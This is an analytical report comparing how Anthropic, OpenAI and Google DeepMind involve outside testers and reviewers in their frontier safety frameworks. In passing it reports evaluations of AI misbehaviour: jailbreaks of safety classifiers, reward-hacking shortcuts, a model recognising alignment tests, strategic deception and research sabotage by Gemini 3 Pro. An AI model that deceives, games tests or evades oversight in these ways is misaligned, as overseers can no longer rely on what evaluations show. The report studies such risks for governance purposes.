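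Anthropic's policy treated outside findings as something to include when available, but for nuclear and chemical weapons the company depended on governments. It ran no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own and relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, its formal partner since February 2024. To protect nuclear secrets, the agency gives Anthropic only high-level results and guidance, which Anthropic does not publish. Anthropic also ran no specific chemical evaluations, and drew on analysis by the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute.

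Anthropic then used its option to consult external experts on the final evaluation results before the final decision. It does not name the experts or describe their advice in its account of the process. The internal team that tested the models finished the Capability Report, a second internal team criticised it, and the RSO and chief executive made the decision. Anthropic shared its complete assessment, including sensitive results it did not publish, with its outside red-teamers and pre-deployment evaluators.

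The outside findings on Opus 4 supported a decision that Anthropic had largely made already. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company decided after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 that its next, most advanced model would get stronger protections even if it had not yet found them necessary. At launch, Anthropic also cited reports from some outside testers that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. Deloitte's finding on Sonnet 4 may have mattered more, because Anthropic released that model with only the ordinary safeguards, and if the finding was wrong, the public had access to a dangerous model without the new protections.

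### Outside tests of the new safeguards

Anthropic's main new protection was a set of classifiers, AI models that monitor conversations and block dangerous material. The company worried most about universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past the protections on many questions. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of the internal Safeguards Report, includes the results of a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past an early version of the classifiers on the first question, only four obtained answers to all eight. They needed an estimated 50 hours on average.

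Anthropic warned that the classifiers protecting Opus 4 might be easier to defeat than those in the challenge, because they were smaller and meant to block fewer harmless requests. Before launch, outside researchers attacked the newer classifiers on Sonnet 3.7 in a programme run with HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. The programme moved to Opus 4 only after its release, so these researchers, like ARC with GPT-4, tested something close to the final product. External partners also took part in Anthropic's tests of release candidates, which gave it some evidence about the product itself. The programme and other red-teaming revealed a few potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic found fixes.

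Third-party auditors also examined the initial design of the ASL-3 security controls and made what Anthropic called "important suggestions" for improving it. The company did not name the auditors or describe the suggestions. It held several security certifications that required outside audits, and consulted external partners about how attackers might try to steal its models.

The testing left open how much protection was enough. The policy required measures that made Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. In the Safeguards Report, Anthropic took this to mean putting significant obstacles in the way of the most likely paths to harm. It acknowledged that a stricter reading could cover unlikely paths or demand greater certainty. It also assumed that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available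 on no more than about one day in five to ten.

Experts from Deloitte, SecureBio and a Frontier Model Forum workshop informed the assumptions about attackers. But in the main text of the public report, Anthropic describes no outside review of its overall argument. Red-teamers can show that a jailbreak takes 50 hours to find, but deciding whether that is long enough requires a separate judgment.

Government testers came closer to reviewing the argument. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute with testing the company's assumptions about monitoring and rapid response, and with identifying areas where its threat models might need more evidence. Anthropic listed comprehensive access to its models among the factors that made the testers' red-teaming more effective,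 which supports METR's side of the 2024 dispute.

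## OpenAI's 2025 framework: outside testing when the company judges it warranted

In its second framework, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the audits it had promised in 2023 with three roles for outsiders. They can test what a model can do, try to defeat its safeguards, or give the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) an opinion on the evidence it receives. OpenAI decides each time whether to involve them. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August it was working on a replacement, as Constantin reported.

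### The three outside roles

If OpenAI deems "that a deployment warrants deeper testing" of a model's capabilities, it "will work with third-parties to independently evaluate models", but only "when available and feasible". OpenAI gives the results in a Capabilities Report as an example of what might prompt such testing. It does not specify in this clause who makes the judgment. It is presumably the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which reads the report and can ask for a "deep dive".

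This condition requires OpenAI to conclude only that deeper testing is warranted, not that outside testing is. Read literally, the clause obliges OpenAI to look for outside evaluators whenever SAG orders a deep dive into a model's capabilities. But elsewhere the framework lists outside evaluation among the things a deep dive "may include", along with expert red-teaming and consultations. The framework also does not define "feasible", so OpenAI could probably skip an evaluation that would take too long or expose too much.

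For safeguards, the framework calls for outside testing only if OpenAI judges that a deployment "warrants third party stress testing" and "high quality" testing is available. OpenAI must therefore decide that outsiders should test the safeguards, not just that the safeguards need more testing. It says it "may seek this out in particular" for models over the High threshold, but even then it can test the safeguards entirely with its own staff.

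SAG "may opt to get independent expert opinion" on the evidence, whether a model is above or below the High threshold. Any opinion provided "will form part of the analysis presented to SAG", so staff cannot leave out one they dislike. The experts need not know much about AI. A virologist, for example, could say whether a test covers the laboratory skills needed to make a weapon.

OpenAI did not make any of these roles firmer for the most dangerous models. SAG "retains discretion" over deep dives even when automated tests indicate that a model may have reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without SAG, and the company dropped its 2023 promise to consult the board on SAG's appointments.

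The framework's firmest outside check is on security. For models that reach High, OpenAI requires third-party auditors to validate its security controls regularly, and it promises to summarise the findings publicly from time to time. Like Anthropic's security audits, these checks do not assess the model's capabilities.

### What changed from the 2023 promise

The table compares the 2023 audit clause with the three clauses that replaced it.

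| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders examine | Scorecard evaluations and the matching safeguards | A model's capabilities, its safeguards, or the evidence sent to SAG |
| How they work | They reproduce OpenAI's findings or review its methods | They run their own evaluations, attack the safeguards, or give an opinion |
| Is it required? | Yes, with no minimum frequency | Only if OpenAI judges it warranted; expert opinion is optional |
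| Who can call for it | SAG, OpenAI's leadership or the board | OpenAI, without naming a body; SAG for expert opinion |
| If no evaluator is available | A caveat in two worked examples | An exception written into both testing clauses |
| Records | Audit trails open to the board and, with redactions, to staff | No separate provision for outside work |

The outside check on low ratings was the most important thing OpenAI dropped. Under the 2025 framework, outside evaluators may never test a model that scores low on OpenAI's automated tests, because OpenAI relies largely on those scores to decide whether deeper testing is warranted.

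OpenAI also dropped its promise to keep enabling external research and government access for model releases. The board lost its explicit right to request an audit, but it can still require information from leadership and order a different course of action, so it could presumably insist on an audit. OpenAI's list of twelve key changes in the new framework includes a lower priority for safety drills, another of its 2023 accountability measures, but not the end of the audit promise.

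SAG and leadership still decide when outsiders take part. An outsider can still review OpenAI's methods, but now only if SAG wants an opinion. The framework no longer lists reproducing OpenAI's results as a task for outsiders.

The additions could make outside work more useful when it happens, because outsiders can now run their own tests and attack the safeguards. OpenAI also tied both kinds of testing to particular deployments, whereas the 2023 clause let SAG schedule audits independently of any release.

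### A model close to High in biology

A model could beat expert scores on three of OpenAI's four automated biology tests and fall just short on the fourth, which asks it to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. Staff would put the scores in a Capabilities Report. Because the scores are only indicative, SAG could use its "holistic judgment" to find that the model is below High. OpenAI could then release the model without a Safeguards Report or any outside testing.

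If SAG instead finds that the model has reached High, staff write a Safeguards Report. It might cover a novice who tricks the model into answering forbidden questions, or who opens new accounts after a ban. OpenAI's own red-teamers can supply all the evidence that the protections work, so the security auditors may be the only outsiders involved. OpenAI expects most deployments to reuse existing safeguards and need little new stress-testing, so some of the evidence may come from an earlier model. If SAG is satisfied, it recommends deployment and leadership approves.

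The framework also allows a much more thorough process. Before deciding whether the model is High, SAG could order a deep dive in which an outside laboratory studies how much the model helps novices, and independent evaluators test a version that does not refuse requests. A biologist could advise SAG on whether these were the right tests. OpenAI begins work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, so outside red-teamers could start attacking the safeguards before SAG reaches its formal finding. SAG could then ask for another round of attacks after staff fix the weaknesses, and get a separate opinion on the finished Safeguards Report.

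Both processes comply with the framework. Even after the longer process, leadership could approve the release against the advice of every outsider, though the board could reverse the decision.

### The outside work OpenAI describes

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) covers three kinds of outside work: independent evaluations, methodology reviews and "expert probing". These only partly match the roles in the framework.

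For GPT-5, independent evaluators tested the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive people and evade oversight, plan laboratory work, and carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI gave evaluators early versions of the model and some of its own test results. Groups working on biology and cybersecurity could test the model with and without its safety protections, and several other groups could read its step-by-step reasoning. These evaluators had far better access than ARC Evals had to GPT-4. OpenAI wrote that these evaluations "supplement" its own evaluations under the framework, so it is unclear whether it regarded them as applications of the capability clause or as extra work.

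In expert probing, specialists use a model on tasks from their own field and fill in surveys about how much it helped. OpenAI invited a panel to try their own biological scenarios on GPT-5 and on ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. The panel used versions that would answer any request. The experts scored how useful the guidance would be to someone like themselves and to a less experienced person. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model could bring a motivated novice much closer to success. The results formed part of its overall assessment for both launches, though an expert's guess about what a novice could do is weaker evidence than a trial with novices.

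Methodology reviews are closest to the expert opinions that SAG may seek. OpenAI's main example is the review of its work on gpt-oss.

### The gpt-oss review

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train further. Users can remove its safety training, and OpenAI cannot recall it. SAG therefore needed to know whether a malicious user could train the model to High capability in biology or cybersecurity.

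*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) described how OpenAI staff tried to do this themselves. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, then to do better in biology, using specialist data and web browsing, and in cybersecurity, using hacking challenges. In biology, the retrained model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and SAG concluded that gpt-oss was too.

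OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang as outside reviewers of this method. They received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data, and results from trying the method on another model, o4-mini. They also had an hour to question the researchers.

According to METR (2025), OpenAI wanted recommendations only on drawing out dangerous capabilities or adding tests. The recommendations had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 business days. An earlier version of the guidelines also covered safeguards. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

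The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as highly urgent. METR made 17 of the 22. OpenAI counted nine of those 17 as adopted, while METR counted eight as implemented and one as partly addressed.

Several of the changes concerned ProtocolQA, a test of finding and fixing errors in laboratory procedures. METR focused on it because o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the three other biology tests, so a flaw in ProtocolQA could have affected whether OpenAI treated a model as High. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran the models on a corrected version. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on more examples of faulty procedures, so that a low score would be less likely to reflect a lack of practice. It also added a similar test built from procedures not available online.

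OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations:

- Let the model make several attempts at every test and count the best. OpenAI had done some of this already and expected little further gain.
- Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it does not fully reflect the problems people meet in a real laboratory. OpenAI replied that the test measured something its other tests did not.
- Compare open and closed models in a way that accounts for the closed models' refusals. OpenAI expected to learn little, because closed models had rarely refused most of its test questions.

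These answers are reasonable, and readers can judge them because OpenAI published them. The reviewers improved the evidence before OpenAI made a decision it could not reverse.

METR made less progress on how OpenAI interprets the evidence. It had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, including which expert scores the model would have to beat. OpenAI answered that it uses a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds or the reasons for them. METR could therefore judge whether OpenAI had tested the model well, but not how close the scores were to OpenAI's threshold for High.

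SecureBio also tested the retrained model. It found that the model was generally better on biology tasks than R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and the strongest open model available at the time, but less reliable than o3. Two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out after SecureBio had finished, and OpenAI compared gpt-oss with them itself. OpenAI relied partly on those comparisons when it concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

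OpenAI used outsiders here before finding that the model was below High, although nothing in the framework required it to do so.

OpenAI said it asked for a review because few organisations outside the major AI companies could repeat such large training experiments. That is a good reason not to ask METR to retrain the model from the beginning, but a company can do the retraining itself and let outsiders run their own tests on the result, as SecureBio's work shows.

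### Advice to outside evaluators

By May 2026 OpenAI was also advising evaluators on how to work. Its guide, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), starts with the claim an evaluation is meant to support. An evaluator might want to know the most a model can do, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how it compares with other models, and each question calls for a different setup. To compare models fairly, an evaluator should give them the same tasks and budget, but a standard setup may hide what one of them could do with better tools.

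Much of the advice concerns the "harness", the software that gives a model tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after a mistake. A model may fail a long task with a simple harness and complete it with a better one. A larger budget can also improve results. When the UK AI Security Institute raised its limit in one cybersecurity evaluation from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI therefore recommends that evaluators report such a result as performance under a particular harness and budget rather than as the most the model can do.

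The playbook also covers errors that can make a score misleading. Some tasks are broken. A model may refuse a task it could do, already know the answer from its training data, or find a shortcut that earns credit without doing the work. METR at first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. It lowered the estimate to about six hours after discounting successes that came from such shortcuts.

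It is harder to tell whether a model is deliberately doing badly. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, told GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release, giving it a reason to underperform. The model still answered correctly. But in 52% of the samples, Apollo found signs that the model had recognised a test of its alignment, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would act outside tests.

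This advice matters for the framework because a poor outside test can be worse than none. If an evaluator with a small budget finds nothing dangerous, SAG might take the result as independent evidence that the model is below High. OpenAI says it gives evaluators guidance on getting the strongest performance from its models, and access to the models' reasoning where they need it to detect deception. It has not promised either for every evaluation, and the playbook does not commit OpenAI to commissioning any outside evaluations.

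OpenAI also asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own coding agent. This is sensible because many users will rely on Codex and evaluators can add their own methods. But an evaluator short of time may do little beyond the baseline, and so miss the same things as OpenAI's staff.

### Arguments over the flexible wording

In 2025, OpenAI argued for flexibility mainly because of the pace of its releases. Advances in reasoning allowed it to improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI therefore wanted automated tests that could keep up with these releases, with occasional deep dives to check that the tests measured the right things. A strict rule requiring outside testing could delay a minor update for weeks while an outside team repeated tests that had found nothing the month before.

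*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI has rushed evaluations to finish them before a release, and suggests a safety buffer, under which OpenAI would assume a model is somewhat more capable than its test results show. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do and says it accounts for the uncertainty, but it did not set a buffer. The pace of releases is a poor reason not to have outsiders review the tests themselves. OpenAI reuses many of its automated tests from model to model, so an outsider could review them between releases without delaying anything.

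The same critic called the new wording on outside evaluation "weaker but more honest" than the 2023 audit promise. The critic says OpenAI ignored that promise, which is hard to confirm without published audits, and expects OpenAI's leadership to do what it wants regardless of the framework. The best evidence against this view is the amount of outside work OpenAI has arranged since, including the review of gpt-oss, which led to real changes. But OpenAI could stop arranging such work without breaking the 2025 framework's terms, and it would be most tempted to do so when a competitor was about to release a better model.

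OpenAI could have made a firmer commitment without being dishonest, for example by promising an outside evaluation whenever a model came within a stated distance of High, unless no qualified evaluator was available. OpenAI has good reason to want that exception, because evaluators need specialist skills, secure facilities and steady funding. It offers to pay all its outside assessors and never makes payment depend on the result. A shortage of evaluators does not explain why OpenAI should also decide whether a close case warrants an outside evaluation.

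Publication is another point of dispute. Outside assessors sign nondisclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI says this protects confidential information and ensures accuracy. Under the contract excerpts it released, results from work with an unreleased model are OpenAI's confidential information, so an evaluator who found something alarming before a release could not warn the public without permission. In September 2026, OpenAI set out principles for outside assessors that include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

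OpenAI has approved detailed reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular, so its control over publication has not generally kept outside findings secret. For the gpt-oss review, however, METR disclosed that OpenAI had asked it to remove a reference to differences between the draft and published papers, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR had mentioned these differences while discussing OpenAI's response to its request for clear criteria for High. METR said the edit did not change its conclusions, but readers cannot check this without seeing the removed text.

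METR also proposed that, ideally, a company would publish its thresholds and not change them for each new model. If new tests made that impractical, METR's compromise was for the company to update the thresholds regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests. OpenAI could then still weigh other evidence in a close case, but a reviewer would know whether it had moved the threshold after seeing the score.

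## Google DeepMind's revisions, February 2025 to April 2026

Google DeepMind has revised its framework three times since the exploratory first version of May 2024. None of the revisions requires an outsider to take part in assessing a model. Like OpenAI, the company decides case by case whether it needs outside evaluators or experts, but gives less detail about what they would do. It has still had outside groups test its Gemini models.

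Version 3.1 is the latest version of the framework. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reported on 23 September that it was still the newest on the company's list. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, still used the capability levels introduced in version 3.1.

### What each version offers outsiders

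Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) permits outside testing but does not require it. In the framework's plainest sentence on the subject, the company says it "may use additional external evaluators" if it needs their expertise to judge how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level (CCL).

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) omits that sentence. Instead, the company's further analysis of a model includes reviewing "external evaluations" where appropriate. This allows staff to consider tests that Google did not arrange, such as a university study, but the company no longer mentions asking anyone to run tests. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) has the same wording.

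The table shows how the main provisions on outsiders changed.

| | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests | "may use additional external evaluators" | Reviews external evaluations "as appropriate" | As in 3.0 | Discretionary |
| Outside experts | "as needed" once a model sets off an alert | As in 2.0 | As in 2.0, and also for the new tracked levels | Conditional on the company's view of the need |
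| Engaging outsiders, including governments | No such sentence | "may engage" them | As in 3.0 | Discretionary |
| Telling governments about an unmitigated risk | "aim to share" information | As in 2.0 | As in 2.0 | Conditional, and then only an aim |
| Telling other organisations | "may also consider" it | As in 2.0 | As in 2.0 | Discretionary |

The provision on experts comes closest to a firm promise. It applies only when Google DeepMind's own tests show that a model has reached an alert threshold, which the company sets a little below a CCL. The company "will" then assess how close the model is to the CCL and analyse the risk, "involving internal and external experts as needed". Google DeepMind decides whether external experts are needed.

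Versions 3.0 and 3.1 both include the general promise to involve external parties "where required or appropriate". "Required" presumably refers to legal duties, because nothing else in the framework requires outside involvement. Both versions also list bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, among the safeguards the company might use. Google DeepMind promises to test its safeguards, for example by red-teaming, but does not commit to using outside red-teamers.

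Under versions 3.0 and 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind also assesses its own compliance at least once a year, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the result. Anthropic had promised in 2024 to commission a third party to assess its compliance with its own framework.

### Deciding that a model is near a threshold

Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind does a full capability assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside Google. When it updates the model, staff look at benchmark scores and other signs of improvement, and repeat the full assessment only if the update could seriously undermine the company's case that the risk is acceptable. The company can also skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible internal body accepts the risk.

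As in the first version, the assessment consists mainly of early warning evaluations. In the hacking tests described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), for example, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models, which put it over the alert threshold for cybersecurity. The company then relied on 13 newer challenges, each simulating a complete multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro could not finish any of them, and Google DeepMind found that it had not reached the CCL.

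A harder test is a sensible response to an alert, and a third party had helped build both sets of challenges, but Google DeepMind chose which test would settle the question. Version 3.1 also lets the company change the alert threshold without any outsider's agreement if the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL.

The company's findings on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons show how much the definition of a CCL can matter. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the CBRN alert threshold. For a time, staff could not rule out that it had also reached the CCL, though they later concluded that it had not. Under version 2.0, a model reached the CCL if it could significantly help someone with few resources carry out scientific procedures, and so make that person much more able to cause mass casualties. Version 3.0 redefined the CCL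 by the additional harm expected in particular scenarios. Gemini 3 Pro then came out below the alert threshold, although it beat Deep Think on some biology tests.

Google DeepMind had a good reason for the new definition, because answering biology questions well is weak evidence that a model could help a novice in a laboratory. It also kept safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution. But readers cannot tell how much of the result came from the new definition, and the framework did not require anyone outside the company to review the change.

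The CCLs for automated AI research would be the hardest for outsiders to check. A model reaches one of them if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has sped up substantially as a result. Google DeepMind may judge this partly from information about its own research. That makes sense, since the company can see how its researchers work, but an evaluator with access only to the model would lack much of the evidence.

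In version 3.1, Google DeepMind added two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". One covers CBRN weapons and concerns the same kinds of attackers as the CCL. The other covers stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight) and situational awareness (the ability to find and use relevant facts about where and how the model is running). A model reaches the second TCL if the company "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards.

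Version 3.0 used nearly the same definition for a CCL that was "illustrative only" and did not affect release decisions. Under version 3.1, a model that reaches the level must go through periodic risk assessments, which also cover high-risk uses inside Google. The company will again involve outside experts "as needed". It can involve them before an alert, while it is still working out how close a model is to a TCL, but it does not have to.

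### Who approves the safeguards

When a model reaches a CCL, staff write a safety case, an argument that safeguards have reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. Under version 2.0, a "corporate governance body" had to find the safety case adequate before the model became generally available. Version 3.0 extended this rule to all external releases, and to large-scale internal use of models that had reached a CCL for AI research.

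Version 3.1 requires an internal "governance function" to approve a residual risk assessment, an estimate of the danger that remains with safeguards in place. The assessment must include a safety case for a model at a CCL, but not for one at a TCL. The approvers can consider whether other companies' models are similarly capable and poorly protected, which would reduce the risk added by another release. Google DeepMind does not have to show the assessment to any outsider first.

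Version 2.0 gave more detail about these approvers. It named the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council and the Google Trust & Compliance Council as examples of bodies that would approve the company's plan for responding to an alert. Version 3.0 omitted both the names and that approval step.

Version 3.1 adds a three-sentence governance section. In it, Google DeepMind describes its internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive", says it has allocated responsibilities across the organisation, and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures". The section does not name a decision-maker or mention any outside members.

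### Telling a government about a risk

In all three versions, Google DeepMind aims to share information with the appropriate authorities if it finds that a model has reached a CCL and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". This information could include test results and plans for reducing the risk.

Google DeepMind itself decides whether a model qualifies for information sharing. A model that had reached the critical capability level for biological weapons would not qualify if the company thought its safeguards were good enough. Even for a model that did qualify, the company promises only to "aim to" share information, and only where this would help make AI safer. Anthropic's 2024 policy made a firmer commitment to tell the US government whenever a model needed more than the basic safeguards.

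Such a warning could be valuable because officials might have powers to act on it, but it would give them no role in deciding whether the model was dangerous or the safeguards were adequate. For that role, they would depend on a separate sentence, added in version 3.0, under which Google DeepMind "may engage" outsiders, including governments, to inform how it develops and releases models.

Governments can get access without any such warning, as they did with Gemini 4 Argon, Google's most powerful model at the time. According to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Hürriyet Daily News, 1 October 2026), Google was voluntarily giving the US government early access and otherwise releasing the model only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts.

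### Outside tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in early 2025, while version 2.0 of its framework was in force, and was slow to explain what outsiders had done on the model. Fortune (2025) asked whether the company had submitted it to the UK AI Security Institute or the US AI Safety Institute, but Google's spokesperson did not address the question. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the UK institute.

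According to *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, Google then published a model card, a short safety report, on 16 April 2025 without mentioning outside testing. Twelve days later, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not identify them.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison of AI companies based partly on their survey responses, gave more detail in November. The testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro included civil society groups and commercial organisations, which were still unnamed. They covered autonomous systems, cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and risks to society. At least one had continuous access for more than three weeks, and none for more than five. Google DeepMind paid the testers and let them choose their own methods. It did not log or keep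 their prompts or the model's answers, though some testers agreed to share them.

Google DeepMind's external testers could use Gemini with its safety filters switched off, but they could not examine its internals. They had more time than OpenAI's testers of GPT-5, none of whom had continuous access for more than three weeks. But some of OpenAI's testers had a version without refusal training, while Gemini might still have refused some requests.

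The testers gave their analyses and raw data to Google DeepMind, whose own experts rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. The tested version was labelled "Preview 05-06", which suggests a date in May 2025. If so, people had already been using an earlier preview for weeks.

### Outside tests of Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind published much more about Gemini 3 Pro, which it assessed under version 3.0. Independent groups tested the model in every risk area, using their own methods, and the company wrote that their findings "informed the CCL determination". It did not name the groups, and it published their findings as short summaries in its own report. These were the main results:

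- **Chemical and biological weapons:** Testers found that the model could save time for people with technical training. It gave less trained people little help and sometimes made them do worse.
- **Radiological and nuclear weapons:** Testers rated its potential for misuse "moderate", the second of four grades.
- **Cybersecurity:** The model was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but still struggled with hard ones.
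- **Manipulation:** Testers used about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful answers.
- **Automated AI research:** The model was better at sabotaging research than earlier Gemini models, but it did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage.
- **Misalignment:** In certain limited circumstances, the model showed a "substantial propensity for strategic deception".

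Some of these tests fit the company's thresholds better than others. The CCL for manipulation concerns whether a model can change people's beliefs and behaviour, which counting harmful answers does not measure. Google DeepMind's own study of 610 people came closer to measuring this. It compared participants who talked with a chatbot with others who read flashcards containing arguments on the same topic.

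The external evaluators tested an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, as ARC Evals had tested an earlier version of GPT-4. Google DeepMind found that the final version was not materially different in capability, and ran limited extra tests on weapons to check. This is better evidence than OpenAI had in 2023, but Google DeepMind made the comparison itself.

The one outside group named was Panoplia Laboratories, which had run a randomised trial to see whether AI models helped novices with physical laboratory work, compared with using the internet alone. The Frontier Model Forum coordinated the trial and helped pay for it. Google DeepMind considered the preliminary results, but they were only indirect evidence about Gemini 3 Pro because the trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models.

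The finding on deception best shows how Google DeepMind handles an unwelcome result from external evaluators. The company published it and accepted that users might occasionally encounter such behaviour. But its own experts decided how much the finding mattered, and they concluded that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. The model had solved one of the company's four stealth challenges and three of its 11 situational awareness challenges.

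The October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon likewise has sections on independent testing for CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation.

### A review with little access

Google DeepMind had used the same reasoning about stealth and situational awareness in a 2025 safety case, which argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues examined the safety case using public documents in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months. The company clarified its main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in its release decision, how widely Google would use the model internally, or what counted as severe harm, so they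 wrote their own definition of severe harm, which included losses above $1 billion. They also argued that a person or model can do great damage without much stealth, and cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in 2024. That was an accident, so it is weak evidence about deliberate sabotage, but it casts doubt on the company's claim that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm. The reviewers found this gap from the published argument alone and could not find out whether Google DeepMind had unpublished evidence to fill it.

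### The dispute over internal judgment

In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI, which researches AI governance, welcomed version 3.1's tracked levels and stronger security. The critic's main complaint was that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". Google DeepMind does not specify when it would involve outside experts, what they would do or what information they would receive. It also does not specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The critic pointed to Anthropic, which by then had committed to outside review of its Risk Reports under certain conditions.

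*Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reported on 30 August that about 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks would move in September from DeepMind to the part of Google that handles public policy and government relations. The move could make them more independent of the researchers who build the models, but it could also put them under pressure from colleagues whose job is to protect Google's position with regulators. Version 3.1 does not name the body that approves a release, so readers cannot tell how the move would affect release decisions.

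Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, described Google DeepMind's approach as based on evidence, proportionate to the severity of each risk, and informed by work with experts in industry, academia and government. In the framework, the company says that the science of assessing AI risk is still developing, so its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and that it cannot always predict which safeguards future models will need.

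These are good reasons not to fix a list of tests or pass marks years in advance, but they do not justify letting the company also decide whether anyone else examines the result. The tests of Gemini 3 Pro better support the company's position, since Google DeepMind arranged outside work in every risk area without having promised to. They also show that it could make such a promise without changing its practice much.

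Google DeepMind also argues that some protections do little good unless every developer adopts them. This is a reasonable point about security, because a thief who cannot steal one company's model may be able to steal a similar one elsewhere. But it is a weak argument against outside review, which could catch a mistake about Gemini whether or not other companies had their own models reviewed.

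## Anthropic's third policy: when outside review is required, February to July 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which promised, for the first time, an outside review of the company's whole case about risk. In such a review, an outside organisation would read a nearly complete version of Anthropic's Risk Report and publish its criticism. Anthropic has to arrange one only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The company revised the policy four more times by July, and one revision allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to ask for a review in other cases.

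### Why Anthropic moved to Risk Reports

Under the second policy, Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards unless staff argued in a Capability Report that a model was far enough below a threshold.

When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it said that thresholds had been much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic added that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards its policy would require at higher thresholds.

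Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason in a personal post. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, its policy would have required it to pause or slow down, at great cost. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. A Risk Report is meant to reduce that pressure because it only has to describe the current level of risk, whatever that is.

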